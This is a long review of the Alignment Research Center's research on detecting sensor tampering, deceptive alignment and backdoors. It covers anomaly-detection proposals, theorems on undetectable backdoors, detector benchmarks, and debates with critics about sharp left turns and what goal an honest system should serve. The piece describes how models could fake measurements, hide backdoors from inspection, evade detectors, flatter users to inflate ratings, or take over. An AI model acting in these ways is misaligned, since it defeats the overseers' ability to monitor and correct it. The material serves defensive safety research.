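If the AI tampers with both sensors instead, the explanation must include how the tampering affects the camera and how it affects the plate. But tampering with both was so rare in D that the explanation can leave out its effect on the agreement between the sensors. Their agreement on the new input therefore remains unexplained, and the algorithm flags it.

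Xu hopes to use a kind of explanation that does not have to include all of its logical consequences. Such an explanation could cover why each sensor detects a diamond without covering why both do, which Xu acknowledged sounds absurd. Cumulant propagation is a possible model, since someone can leave out one contribution to a covariance without changing anything else.

Xu illustrated the test's purpose with five levers that each cost $1 to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, the fourth turns on one sensor, and the fifth turns on the other. An AI whose only goal is to have both sensors on will pull the last two for $2 and let the robber take the diamond. The test should reject that plan and accept the wall, which costs $3.

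Filan suggested that an AI good at getting what it wants might defeat the test, because its wish for both sensors to show a diamond would explain both readings at once. Xu replied that an explanation has to describe how the plan works, and a plan that fakes both readings must still interfere with each sensor. But he found this area confusing, and said it was simpler to consider a model that predicts the results of plans without choosing any.

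Filan also asked about helpful changes that affect the sensors, such as more reliable electronics. Xu tentatively suggested making such changes gradually. For example, if people added a sixth camera to five existing ones, the AI would ignore it at first. People would use the old cameras to check that everything was still all right, then build a new clean set with all six.

### Tampering that is only half done

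A later proposal at ARC, which Matolcsi thinks grew out of the two-sensor idea, relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose an AI honestly defends the diamond and somebody deletes half of its actions. It might no longer lock the door, and the robber would get in, but the cameras would all show the same empty vault. If the AI's plan was to fake every camera's picture, deleting half of it might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. A program could therefore run the predictor on parts of the AI's plan, and flag the plan if carrying out any part alone would make the cameras disagree.

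Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but sees four weak points. The first is that nobody knows how to carry it out, or why heuristic arguments would be the right tool. If the plan were in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and see what the predictor outputs. This is harder when the plan is in a code that people can't read and it is unclear what counts as one action. Even then, he thinks researchers could learn a lot by deleting or disturbing parts at random. He supports such experiments, but they don't seem to need the rest of ARC's theory.

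The second problem is the number of combinations. A plan with 100 actions has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, so no program could try them all. Matolcsi is not very worried about this because an efficient search might find the revealing subsets.

The problem is more serious if the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras or builds another AI to do it. If only half of the hiring is carried out, the tampering will probably either succeed or not happen, and both outcomes look consistent. ARC could respond by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include separate facts about how the hired people tamper with each camera, and removing one should produce an inconsistent picture. But an honest plan also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the picture would stay consistent without that fact.

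Delegation to another AI is a general difficulty for ARC's approach. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano agreed that people would be unsure whether the new AI was aligned, and said the AI that built it would be unsure too. He does not promise that aligned systems will succeed in aligning their successors. ARC would try to give the aligned systems good techniques, just as it tries to help human researchers.

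Finally, Matolcsi considers a robber who also tampers with cameras, so an honest AI would have to protect the cameras as well as the diamond. If someone deleted half of the AI's actions, the robber could fake the pictures on the unprotected cameras while the others showed the real scene, and the test would flag the honest AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this problem and had no solution.

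### A hope that is not yet a conjecture

One reader of Christiano's post called the approach unfalsifiable because ARC seemed to define what a model "knows" by the explanation of its output. A model that knew about a theft would then have an unusual explanation by definition. Christiano replied that people could still look for a counterexample, which would be a plausible case where gradient descent produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, but no heuristic argument distinguishes this from the model's normal behavior. He admitted that the search is difficult without an exact definition of a heuristic argument.

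In his essay for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer wrote that mechanistic anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked. But as of June 2026, he said, nobody had stated the idea as a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He could not explain how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the work was "mostly on the back burner" while they tried to understand why models perform well at all. Xu had already thought in 2023 that the work would most likely produce nothing.

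*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives a similar account of ARC's priorities. Christiano still believes that explanations will help developers train models on the causes of what people observe, but ARC has not spent much time on this recently because he expects finding explanations to be the bottleneck.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a way to use an estimator without anomaly detection. Developers could use it to estimate how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The estimate should rise sharply when a model begins a takeover, even though the estimator never calculates whether the model is "trying" to do anything. This fails if the model can take over in a way that an investigation would not reveal. Estimating what people would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most revealing moment would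 cover more cases, but he considers even this far from bulletproof. He writes that ARC will eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations.

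## Theorems and experiments on telling mechanisms apart

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires a reasonably fast test that can distinguish the normal cause of an output from an abnormal one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether such a test always exists, and its hardest case comes from number theory.

### A composite number that passes for prime

The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. You pick a random number a below n, divide aⁿ by n, and pass n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. For example, 15 fails when a is 2, because dividing 2¹⁵ = 32,768 by 15 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2.

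A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Fermat's little theorem says that if a prime p does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves 1 when divided by p. So a² leaves 1 when divided by 3, a¹⁰ leaves 1 when divided by 11, and a¹⁶ leaves 1 when divided by 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1 in all three cases, so a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If one of the primes divides a, both remainders are 0. Therefore a⁵⁶¹ − a is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of 561.

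A prime passes the Fermat test because it has no smaller factors other than 1, while 561 passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors (3, 11 and 17) gives a divisor of 560. In ARC's analogy, passing the test corresponds to a camera showing smiling people. The people really are happy when the number is prime, and someone has tampered with the camera when it is a Carmichael number such as 561.

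There are only 43 Carmichael numbers below a million, compared with 78,498 primes, so a random sample will hardly ever include one. But a search can still find them. Suppose someone uses the test to look for a "prime" above 3 that is divisible by 3. None exists, so a search that tries many values of a for each number will return 561, a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for plans that look good may return tampering if real success is rare and faking it is easy.

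Better tests can separate the two cases. The Rabin–Miller test, for example, checks smaller powers computed on the way to the result. For n = 561 and a = 2, dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing its square, 2²⁸⁰, leaves 1. If n were prime, only remainders of 1 and n − 1 could have squares that leave 1, so 561 must be composite.

A training process might find the Fermat test without finding a better one. Mathematicians were in this position until the 1970s, and nobody knows an automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a reliable one. ARC wants a method that needs only a short addition, with fewer parameters than the Fermat test, because finding the addition should then be about as easy as finding the test.

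It is debatable whether this example involves two mechanisms, because one rule covers both primes and Carmichael numbers. A number n passes the test for every a exactly when n has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. If primes and Carmichael numbers share a mechanism in a way that honest and faked pictures do not, we can learn little about tampering from the example.

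When he wrote the post, Christiano knew of no function that had two clearly different mechanisms but no known efficient test to tell them apart. He considered this weak evidence, because the claim is sweeping and "mechanism" has no exact definition. He guessed there was a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

If the claim is false, interpretability research faces the same obstacle as ELK, because no amount of understanding would give people an efficient way to recognize tampering. ARC considers three alternatives:

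- **Make tampering harder than the task.** People could add many sensors and study how each might fail. But a successful rebellion could erase the records afterward, and people would depend on staying stronger than AI systems that want to tamper.
- **Make accidental tampering impossible.** If only a system that is trying to tamper could succeed, developers might be able to detect the trying.
- **Define what an AI "knows".** Developers could then check that it understands its situation well enough to recognize its own tampering.

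In a true analogue of the Fermat case, an AI could disempower humanity without knowing it. ARC counts this as a failure that should be prevented, whatever people call it.

### Programs that hide how they work

Cryptography gives a more general reason for doubt. An indistinguishability obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs without changing their outputs. If two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of them a rewritten version came from.

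For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another might calculate n(n + 1)/2. They use different mechanisms to produce the same answers. After obfuscation, no efficient analysis of the code could reveal which mechanism the programmer started with.

Neural networks can represent obfuscated programs, so the same limit applies to their weights. A method that inspects a finished network to learn why it behaves well would fail on an obfuscated one. Cryptographers know how to build obfuscators from well-studied assumptions, but the constructions are far too slow for practical use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for one class of deep networks, even full access to the weights reveals almost nothing about whether the trainer planted a backdoor, a hidden change that affects a model's behavior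 only on certain inputs.

A detector has an easier task than someone inspecting a whole network in advance. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that the detector only has to recognize the dangerous input, called the trigger, when it arrives.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game. It uses a class F of functions that output 0 or 1:

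1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and must say which.

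The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw random examples. In the analogy with deceptive alignment, f is an aligned model, f* is a deceptively aligned one, and x* is an opportunity for betrayal.

The trigger must be chosen at random, or the defender could not win. An attacker who could choose it would take two functions that differ only on that input, and could treat either one as the original and the other as the backdoored version. The analogy between a backdoor and a deceptive model is weakest here, because a deceptive model would use careful reasoning to choose when to act.

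If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, a measure of the class's flexibility. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "output 1 if the number is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly comparable to the number of weights.

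Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defense is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

The defender wins by training new functions on the suspect function's outputs. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, and the chance that any of their outputs was altered is at most 20%. Given that many unaltered examples, a good learner errs at most 0.5% of the time when predicting the original function's output on another random input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions for the given input, and flags the input if the suspect function's output differs from the vote. This method wins at least about 98.5% of games.

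The condition on ε seems realistic for deceptive alignment, since a model that misbehaved more often would probably do so during training and be corrected. But ARC doubts that the method would work for deceptive alignment. The method works because a random trigger is unlikely to affect the new samples, whereas training a new model from scratch could produce deception again for the same reasons.

### When defense has to be fast

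The learning method behind this theorem takes exponential time. A practical defender needs a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Christiano and colleagues show that such a defense exists whenever a class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can use random examples to find a rule that is very probably almost right. The converse is false. Their counterexample assumes an idealized source of random answers and uses a class of functions with random values. Nobody can learn these functions from examples, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a suitable f*.

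Decision trees are a more natural case where defense is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a billion reaches a particular leaf 30 checks down. To alter very few outputs, an attacker needs a trigger that reaches a deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random input seldom reaches a deep leaf in the original, because a tree of limited size has few leaves. The defender therefore flags any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

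This takes a single run of the tree. Christiano and colleagues call the defense "mechanistic" because the defender looks at how the tree arrives at its output on this input, rather than comparing outputs on other inputs. ARC's program needs such defenses, but there are few examples. Thomas Read found a logical formula that shows why a simple extension may fail. The formula has a backdoor on exactly one input, yet on random inputs every step inside it receives each possible pattern of values at least one time in eight. A detector that looks for rare patterns at individual steps would therefore find nothing, although rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor.

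Efficient defense is impossible for programs in general if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist. The theorem covers Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can compute essentially anything neural networks can. In the proof, f uses a secret key to turn each input into a bit that looks random. The attacker makes f* with a "punctured" key, which works everywhere except on x*, and stores the wrong bit for x* separately. The attacker then obfuscates both programs.

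A polynomial-time defender can do only negligibly better than guessing at telling f from f*. The proof uses a third program, which has the punctured key but stores the right bit for x*. This program behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from f* only in the stored bit, and nobody without the full key can efficiently tell whether that bit is right.

A simple test exists here, since it only has to compare the input with x*, but the defender has to find that test in the finished program. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem settles the worst case for anyone who has only the finished program. It does not show that gradient descent would ever produce such a program. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, given how hard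 networks already are to read.

### Watching the structure form

ARC replies that developers have more information than the defender in the game. Anyone with the full secret key could calculate the right bit for x* and catch the attacker at once. Developers can observe all of training, including the data and every weight change, which might serve the same purpose as the key.

In his 2026 essay for the Alignment Research Center, Winer says that monitoring training is necessary for detectors that withstand an adversary. If training were monitored, the estimator's advice would include every fact the model learns. Suppose a model learns that a chemical used to improve refrigerators also destroys the ozone layer, and people do not know about the damage. If the model's harmful plan relied on this fact, the estimator would also have the fact and would predict the catastrophe.

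Nobody has proved that information about training makes detection feasible in the worst case. ARC says only that it "perhaps" can. ARC suggests a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation, but the 2024 theorems do not cover that version.

The comparison with a secret key may also be too favorable. The attacker in the proof starts with a short, readable key and hides it afterward. Gradient descent changes a huge number of weights a little at a time, and a hidden mechanism might never have a more readable earlier form. Training records contain everything needed to reproduce the network, but the no-coincidence principle does not guarantee that a program can extract the structure from them with a reasonable amount of computation.

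### Detectors for faked measurements

Experiments so far have tested simpler detectors, which do not use ARC's kind of explanation. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, introduced four datasets for testing such detectors. Each example has several measurements of whether something good happened. The measurements are always right in a trusted part of the data, but in the untrusted part they can all be positive even when the good outcome did not happen. The detector has to separate these fakes from real successes without correct labels for the untrusted part.

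One set represented the vault as short computer programs. A "robber" and a "protector" changed the contents of a list, and three measurements checked for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in the printed contents. The measurements might be faked by replacing the diamond with an equally hard rock and altering the other two checks. For another set, the language model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that had to earn a certain profit and might deceive its auditor.

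One of the more successful methods was to look for signs of failed tampering. Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the model's internal activity to recognize cases where the measurements disagreed, and hoped it would also react to tampering that had falsified all the measurements. Like ARC's later idea of deleting parts of a plan, this method relies on tampering being fragile.

Four methods clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering did best but remained far from perfect. In the last set, the detector had to notice functions that passed their tests but were wrong. No method helped much on this set, which was the closest to a problem that developers actually face. The models in that experiment were poor at predicting the test results, so they had little knowledge for a detector to use.

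### The same detectors on two models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) returned to the models that answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. According to EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the work, a simple detector scored 0.95 on average in the original experiments, where guessing would score 0.5. But that detector could succeed just by picking up the name Alice.

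Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 "Alice-like" names, which were paired with correct answers, and 16 names paired with Bob's mistakes. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 new names of each kind. A typical detector measured how far the model's internal activity was from its average on the easy questions used for fitting, relative to the usual variation.

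When detectors could also use unlabeled test questions, the best one averaged 0.936 on the model Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable of the two. Averages across all detectors show where the difference arose:

| Questions about | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

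On three other sets of questions, Llama never properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was no anomaly to find. Detectors did badly on sentiment with both models. The clearest evidence that Llama was harder to monitor therefore comes from the set about city populations, which is a narrow basis for a conclusion about more capable models in general.

The result still matters because Llama had learned Bob's mistakes about populations and the detectors could not find them. EleutherAI found that detection depended on the distance between the model's internal activity in the two cases, which was smaller in Llama. More elaborate ways of reading the activity gave nearly the same results as measuring this distance. The group called the findings discouraging and lowered the work's priority.

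These failures are evidence about current methods of reading a model's activity, and about how misleading a good score on one model can be. They are not evidence against ARC's hope that different mechanisms are always distinguishable. The name in the prompt always showed which behavior to expect, so an easy test existed and the detectors missed it.

### A detector that perturbs the weights

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies without reading the model's internal activity. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the same mechanism handles both, changes that raise the loss on one should also raise it on the other. The detector flags the new input if the losses do not rise and fall together.

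One test used a small language model trained to reply with abuse whenever a user's biography described a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982, while four detectors that read internal activity scored between 0.454 and 0.761. Adversarial training can teach a model to evade detectors that read its activity. On a model trained this way, the new method scored 1.000 and the others between 0.365 and 0.910.

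The defense did less well on image models when the attacker had altered very little of the training data. On a scale where 0.5 means no help, its average score fell from 0.93 with 5% of the data altered to 0.63 with 0.1% altered, only slightly above the best rival's 0.59. It also needs much more computation than reading a model's activity does, and it needs a set of trusted inputs on which the model both gives good answers and works in the normal way.

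Good scores on planted backdoors do not show that the method works in the worst case. The method is efficient, so if the cryptographic assumptions hold, the 2024 theorem implies that some backdoored programs would defeat it. Deceptive alignment could also be hard for a reason that does not involve cryptography. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must depend mostly on weights that normal behavior does not need, because otherwise it would spoil that behavior. This is plausible for a backdoor added to a finished model. But if Matolcsi is right that a scheming model behaves well and betrays people for the same reason, changes to the weights might affect the good behavior and the betrayal in much the same way.

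## The objection that these programs avoid the hard part of alignment

In July 2022 Soares reviewed the main alignment research proposals, including ELK, and concluded that almost all of them do not address the central difficulty. He expected ordinary scientific effort to be enough to solve it, but he was pessimistic because he saw so few people making that effort. Other critics think ARC is missing something else: a goal for an honest system to serve, a reason to think that alignment is visible in a computation at all, or a theory of concepts.

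### Capabilities that gradient descent did not produce

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that an AI will at some point become very good at things far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that its good behavior will not carry over. He calls this difficulty the "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left many descendants, and it gave them hunger and a sex drive, which served that end well enough while apes could not reason about descendants. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

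His explanation is that systems learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many kinds of training, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, as arithmetic underlies every fact about counting apples. Systems therefore tend to become generally competent once they get close to it. Nothing similar moves their goals toward what people want. A more capable system also has more reason to get rid of restraints, such as a willingness to be shut down, because it can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running.

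Suppose developers train a reporter alongside a model, and use gradient descent to correct the model whenever the reporter reveals a bad plan. Soares points out that the model's new abilities may not have come from gradient descent. Humans developed most of their technology through culture while their genes hardly changed, and a model might likewise learn by thinking and experimenting. The reporter may also stop understanding the model's thoughts. Someone who had scanned mammals' brains throughout evolution might understand the visual cortex well but not what a human is thinking while doing topology. If the reporter did keep up, its own abilities would have jumped too, and the developers would need a reason to expect it to stay honest.

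One commenter suggested that a model might think, learn and plan for a billion subjective seconds between one step of gradient descent and the next. ARC usually imagines updating the reporter at each step, so all of that learning would happen between updates to the reporter.

Christiano agreed in a long reply that abilities could come from elsewhere, and he named four sources that he thinks about:

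| How the model gains abilities | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| It searches internally for hypotheses or plans that work well | Training has to teach the model to align this search, and an aligned search must be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one |
| Patterns of thought compete inside it, and those that gain influence take over | Developers could run a deliberate search that is more powerful than this accidental one |
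| It works out better ways to think | An aligned model will try to keep its thinking aligned |
| It uses new algorithms that have alignment problems of their own | An aligned model will see these problems and try to solve them |

He found competition between patterns the trickiest problem. In an extreme case, a large enough network might be dangerous before any training, just because some patterns of activity crowd out others during a single run. ARC was not working on this problem because it is far removed from existing systems. He also granted that an aligned model might try to stay aligned and fail, but thought people could only prepare it well, as with future humans.

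As for the reporter, Christiano asked what the model would be computing. Something must keep the model's thinking accurate in new situations, and he asked why the reporter would not stay accurate too. He had tried cases such as a causal model of the world that holds everywhere, longer chains of valid deduction, and trial and error that continues after deployment. He saw no dealbreaker in them and called Soares's account too vague to help him find one.

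Wentworth took this as a flaw in Christiano's method. If the hard part of alignment is stating the problem concretely and faithfully, someone who works only on problems already stated that way will never reach the hard part. He thinks researchers keep running into bottlenecks that feel alike, and should study what those bottlenecks have in common before anyone can state it exactly. He compares ignoring such evidence to claiming to know nothing about an updated Covid vaccine until a large clinical trial is complete.

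Christiano answered that a difficulty is "concrete" if a person can give examples of it and show where each one defeats a plan, even if it has not been formalized. Deceptive alignment passes this test, as does the mismatch between a model's concepts and human ones. In his view, the sharp left turn does not, because nobody has a plan that survives the known failure stories but fails because of it. Wentworth also complained that the method ignores dangers nobody has thought of yet. In a comparison he admitted was unfair, Christiano likened this to a skeptic telling cryptographers to stop fixing a known way of intercepting messages because the real difficulty is that security is hard. But he conceded that his method would be in trouble if a good argument showed that plans will fail without leading to any concrete story of failure.

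In a discussion with Christiano that December, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture came closer to such a story. He imagined a supervising AI that can judge plans up to one day ahead. The AI it supervises then learns to plan years ahead and proposes a disastrous plan, which the supervisor approves. Christiano asked what had improved the planner without improving the supervisor. In the simple scheme they were discussing, both are outputs of one network, trained on the same data.

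Alfour's better answer was that the network might become part of a larger system, which could use notes, tools and other models to think in ways that the network alone cannot. Christiano agreed that in principle such a system could deliberately disempower everyone "without having any kind of internal representation of that fact" in the network. This concession matters for ELK because a reporter that reads the network would then have no latent knowledge of that fact to report.

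Christiano replied that this moves the difficulty to another system without explaining it. If a model is hard to align only because it will go on to build or join a larger system, somebody should be able to say what makes the larger system hard to align. He compared the worry to people before the invention of writing wondering how writing would change human values, which they could reasonably have left to those who came later. Machine learning makes such changes much faster, but it also speeds up the work of dealing with them, so Alfour would have to show that the problem speeds up more than the work does.

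Asking whether oversight improves along with ability is clearer than asking whether a sharp left turn is coming. The analogy with evolution does little to answer the first question, because natural selection had no overseer that learned alongside the apes. Another commenter on Soares's review rejected the analogy altogether, arguing that evolution shaped how people learn and what they find rewarding, and that each person's values then grew out of their own experience. On this view, someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe them out after becoming very powerful. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, sets out the case against a sharp left turn, which is that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI, and sides mostly with the pessimists.

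By 2026 Christiano thought that no conceptually surprising change was needed to get from a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face for reward to one that would try to take over the US government. If he is right, a solution for models like today's would be very valuable even if it failed after a sharp left turn. Soares's position is harder to test. He admits that it has the "inconvenient property" that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late.

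Agent foundations is better suited to this problem in one respect, because a theory of agents that doesn't depend on gradient descent should apply however an agent acquired its abilities. Soares counted the work of Garrabrant and of Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning agents, among the few real attempts on the problem. But he estimated that understanding minds well enough to align them would take a century at the pace of the previous decade. Agent foundations also includes the problem of robust delegation, in which an agent creates a more capable successor. Christiano leaves this problem to aligned models, and neither school has solved it.

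### An honest system still needs something to aim for

Even if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) succeeds, and developers can find out whatever a model knows and estimate how often it will do any given thing, they still have to decide what they want it to do. In Winer's plan for ARC, a mathematical scoring function has to express what they want, and it may be far too slow to run. But nobody has ever written a short set of rules that captures morality, and Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. In comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano says ARC has much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's technical questions than it had in 2025, but Winer reports no such progress on specifying what the model should do.

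The usual way around the problem is to have the AI defer either to what its user will decide later or to its own best guess about what an idealized version of the user would decide. Winer associates the first approach with corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. The second is known as indirect normativity. Winer prefers a modest mixture, in which the AI uses the user's present preferences to keep her safe and help her learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to her future self. The chain of delegation in ARC's earlier work on ELK is a similar idea.

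The difficulty is that the AI can influence the person judging it. Suppose it is helping a woman choose a home. If it gives her plain advice, she will pick one she later rates 7 out of 10. But it can also use flattery and selective facts to steer her to a home she would rate 4 if she saw it clearly, and get her to rate it 9. An AI that maximizes her future rating will choose the second approach.

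Winer says the remedy is decoupled feedback, in which the AI's action must not influence the judgment of that action. For example, a version of the woman whom the AI has not flattered could compare the two homes. She would need an honest description of each, so this solution depends on solving something like ELK. She would also lack what she would have learned by living there. People sometimes come to love a place for good reasons, and a rule that excluded every influence on her judgment would exclude those reasons too.

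Winer says the difference between a good world and one that merely looks good to the user is "a real technical problem, not a philosophical aside". Mechanistic anomaly detection might help tell the two apart, but ARC has mostly set that work aside. Winer suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, they can be used to train a model to defer in either way, but says ARC will not be able to test this for years.

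The missing target matters less if the aim is only to prevent a takeover. Developers can recognize that an AI has seized control of a country without a theory of the good, but they may need one to judge a plan whose harm appears decades later. One reader of Christiano's 2026 announcement asked whether the agenda assumes that somebody can already tell which short-term behavior leads to long-term catastrophe. An estimator can supply that knowledge only if the model has it or people can define the catastrophe well enough to ask about it.

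Agent foundations has the same gap, and Soares leaves it open on purpose. He thinks it is harder to aim an AI at anything than to decide where to aim it. He calls it a doomed endeavor to write down what goodness is, and would instead specify a process for working out what people value. Even that is too hard a goal for the first very capable AI, in his view, so he would give it a simple, limited task that ends the immediate danger. Soares and Winer thus both leave the moral question to a later process. Soares separately objects that honesty is a harder target than diamond. A diamond is carbon in a certain lattice, but whether an answer is truthful depends on what the listener understands by it and which omissions mislead. ARC tries to avoid this problem by restricting itself to narrow, unambiguous questions.

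### Whether alignment is visible in a computation

When Christiano announced his return to ARC in August 2026, one commenter raised a problem that would remain even if every network had a good explanation. The commenter described alignment as a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they mean, the circumstances and the consequences. For example, following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another.

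For example, suppose two companies run identical copies of a model, and someone at each company gives it the same instruction to send a file to an outside address. The first person is allowed to share the file, but the second is stealing it. If nothing in the input reveals this difference, the two computations are identical. Sending the file serves the first company but harms the second, so no analysis of the computation alone could distinguish the two actions.

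The commenter also doubts that anyone could define the relation even with all the context available. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, you would have to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, what the institution permits, how other people were affected and whether the employee could have asked. "What the manager wanted" may not refer to any single thing. A network also has endless correct descriptions at different levels of detail, and you could understand the mechanism completely without knowing which differences matter to people. Formal guarantees are possible for narrower properties, such as never taking an irreversible step without confirmation, but the commenter thinks they work by leaving out the parts of the problem that people care about most.

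ARC never assumed that alignment depends only on a network's weights. Christiano told Filan that by alignment he means intent alignment, which an AI has if it tries to do what its user wants, so his definition already refers to a person. His estimator also takes people's questions about a model in an environment. If they ask how likely they would be to find something terribly wrong if they investigated, the answer depends partly on their own standards. The objection therefore shows that ARC needs information from outside the network, which ARC accepts, but not that the network's mechanism is irrelevant to the answer.

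Another commenter asked Christiano what would keep an explanation tied to the meaning people intended. A mechanism that researchers label "diamond" might respond to diamonds, to pictures of diamonds or to the habits of whoever labeled the training data. The commenter had run a small, informal test on statements that one equation implies another, written in several formal and everyday styles. A probe could tell true implications from false ones within one style, but did little better than chance when the statements used a different template. The test is weak evidence, but it is an example of a detector that learns how statements are worded instead of whether they are true.

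Christiano divided his answer into three cases. ARC is now working on purely computational facts, which have exact meanings, and will then move on to facts that people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. The "main philosophically tangled part" is referring to things that people can't define well. For example, he would like to say that the presence of a diamond is whatever causes certain regularities in what people see. He has some thoughts about why this should work, but says it is "far from a complete story".

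This is the most serious admission in the exchange, because the cases that ELK was meant to solve are of the third kind. How much it matters depends on the danger. Almost any interpretation of what people want rules out an AI takeover, so disputes about a manager's exact intentions do not affect that case. They matter much more for an AI that runs a hospital or drafts laws, where reasonable people disagree about what good service is.

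A theory of ideal agents would not remove the problem. Even if researchers could read an optimizer's exact goal off its weights, they would still need an account of what people want in order to compare the two. Agent foundations does study one relation between agents directly, in its work on delegation. But that work mostly assumes that the delegating agent has a goal to pass on, and the commenter doubts whether the manager has one.

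### Translating between two sets of concepts

ELK aims to get a model that represents the world in its own concepts to answer questions in human ones. Wentworth would first ask when such a translation exists. He wants theorems about which concepts any capable system will form, because tools built on such theorems should keep working when a model's design or its picture of the world changes. He also wants a guarantee that no dangerous thinking can bypass the concepts people can interpret.

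Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain it with different hidden variables. The philosopher W. V. Quine made famous the idea that two theories can agree on every test yet share no internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which one agent's hidden variable must be a function of the other's, and show that without further assumptions no weaker conditions guarantee this.

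To see the idea behind the proof, suppose a person's model of the vault includes a variable D, for whether the diamond is there, and that anyone could work out D from the camera alone or from the pressure plate alone. Suppose also that an AI's model contains another variable, M, that accounts for everything the two sensors have in common, so that their readings are independent once M is known. Given M, the value of D worked out from the camera is then independent of the value worked out from the plate. But the two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is fixed. D is therefore fixed once M is known, which means that M determines D even if M is unlike any concept a person would use.

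This is progress on a question that ARC left to intuition, and the theorems still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. But they don't yet solve the problem of the vault. A perfect forgery breaks the first condition, because nobody can tell from the camera whether the diamond is there. If forgeries are rare, the condition nearly holds on average but fails in the cases that matter. The two agents must also make the same predictions, whereas ARC worries about a predictor that knows more than people do. Finally, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't bound its length. In ARC's counterexamples a translation always existed, but training produced the human simulator instead because the translation was too complicated.

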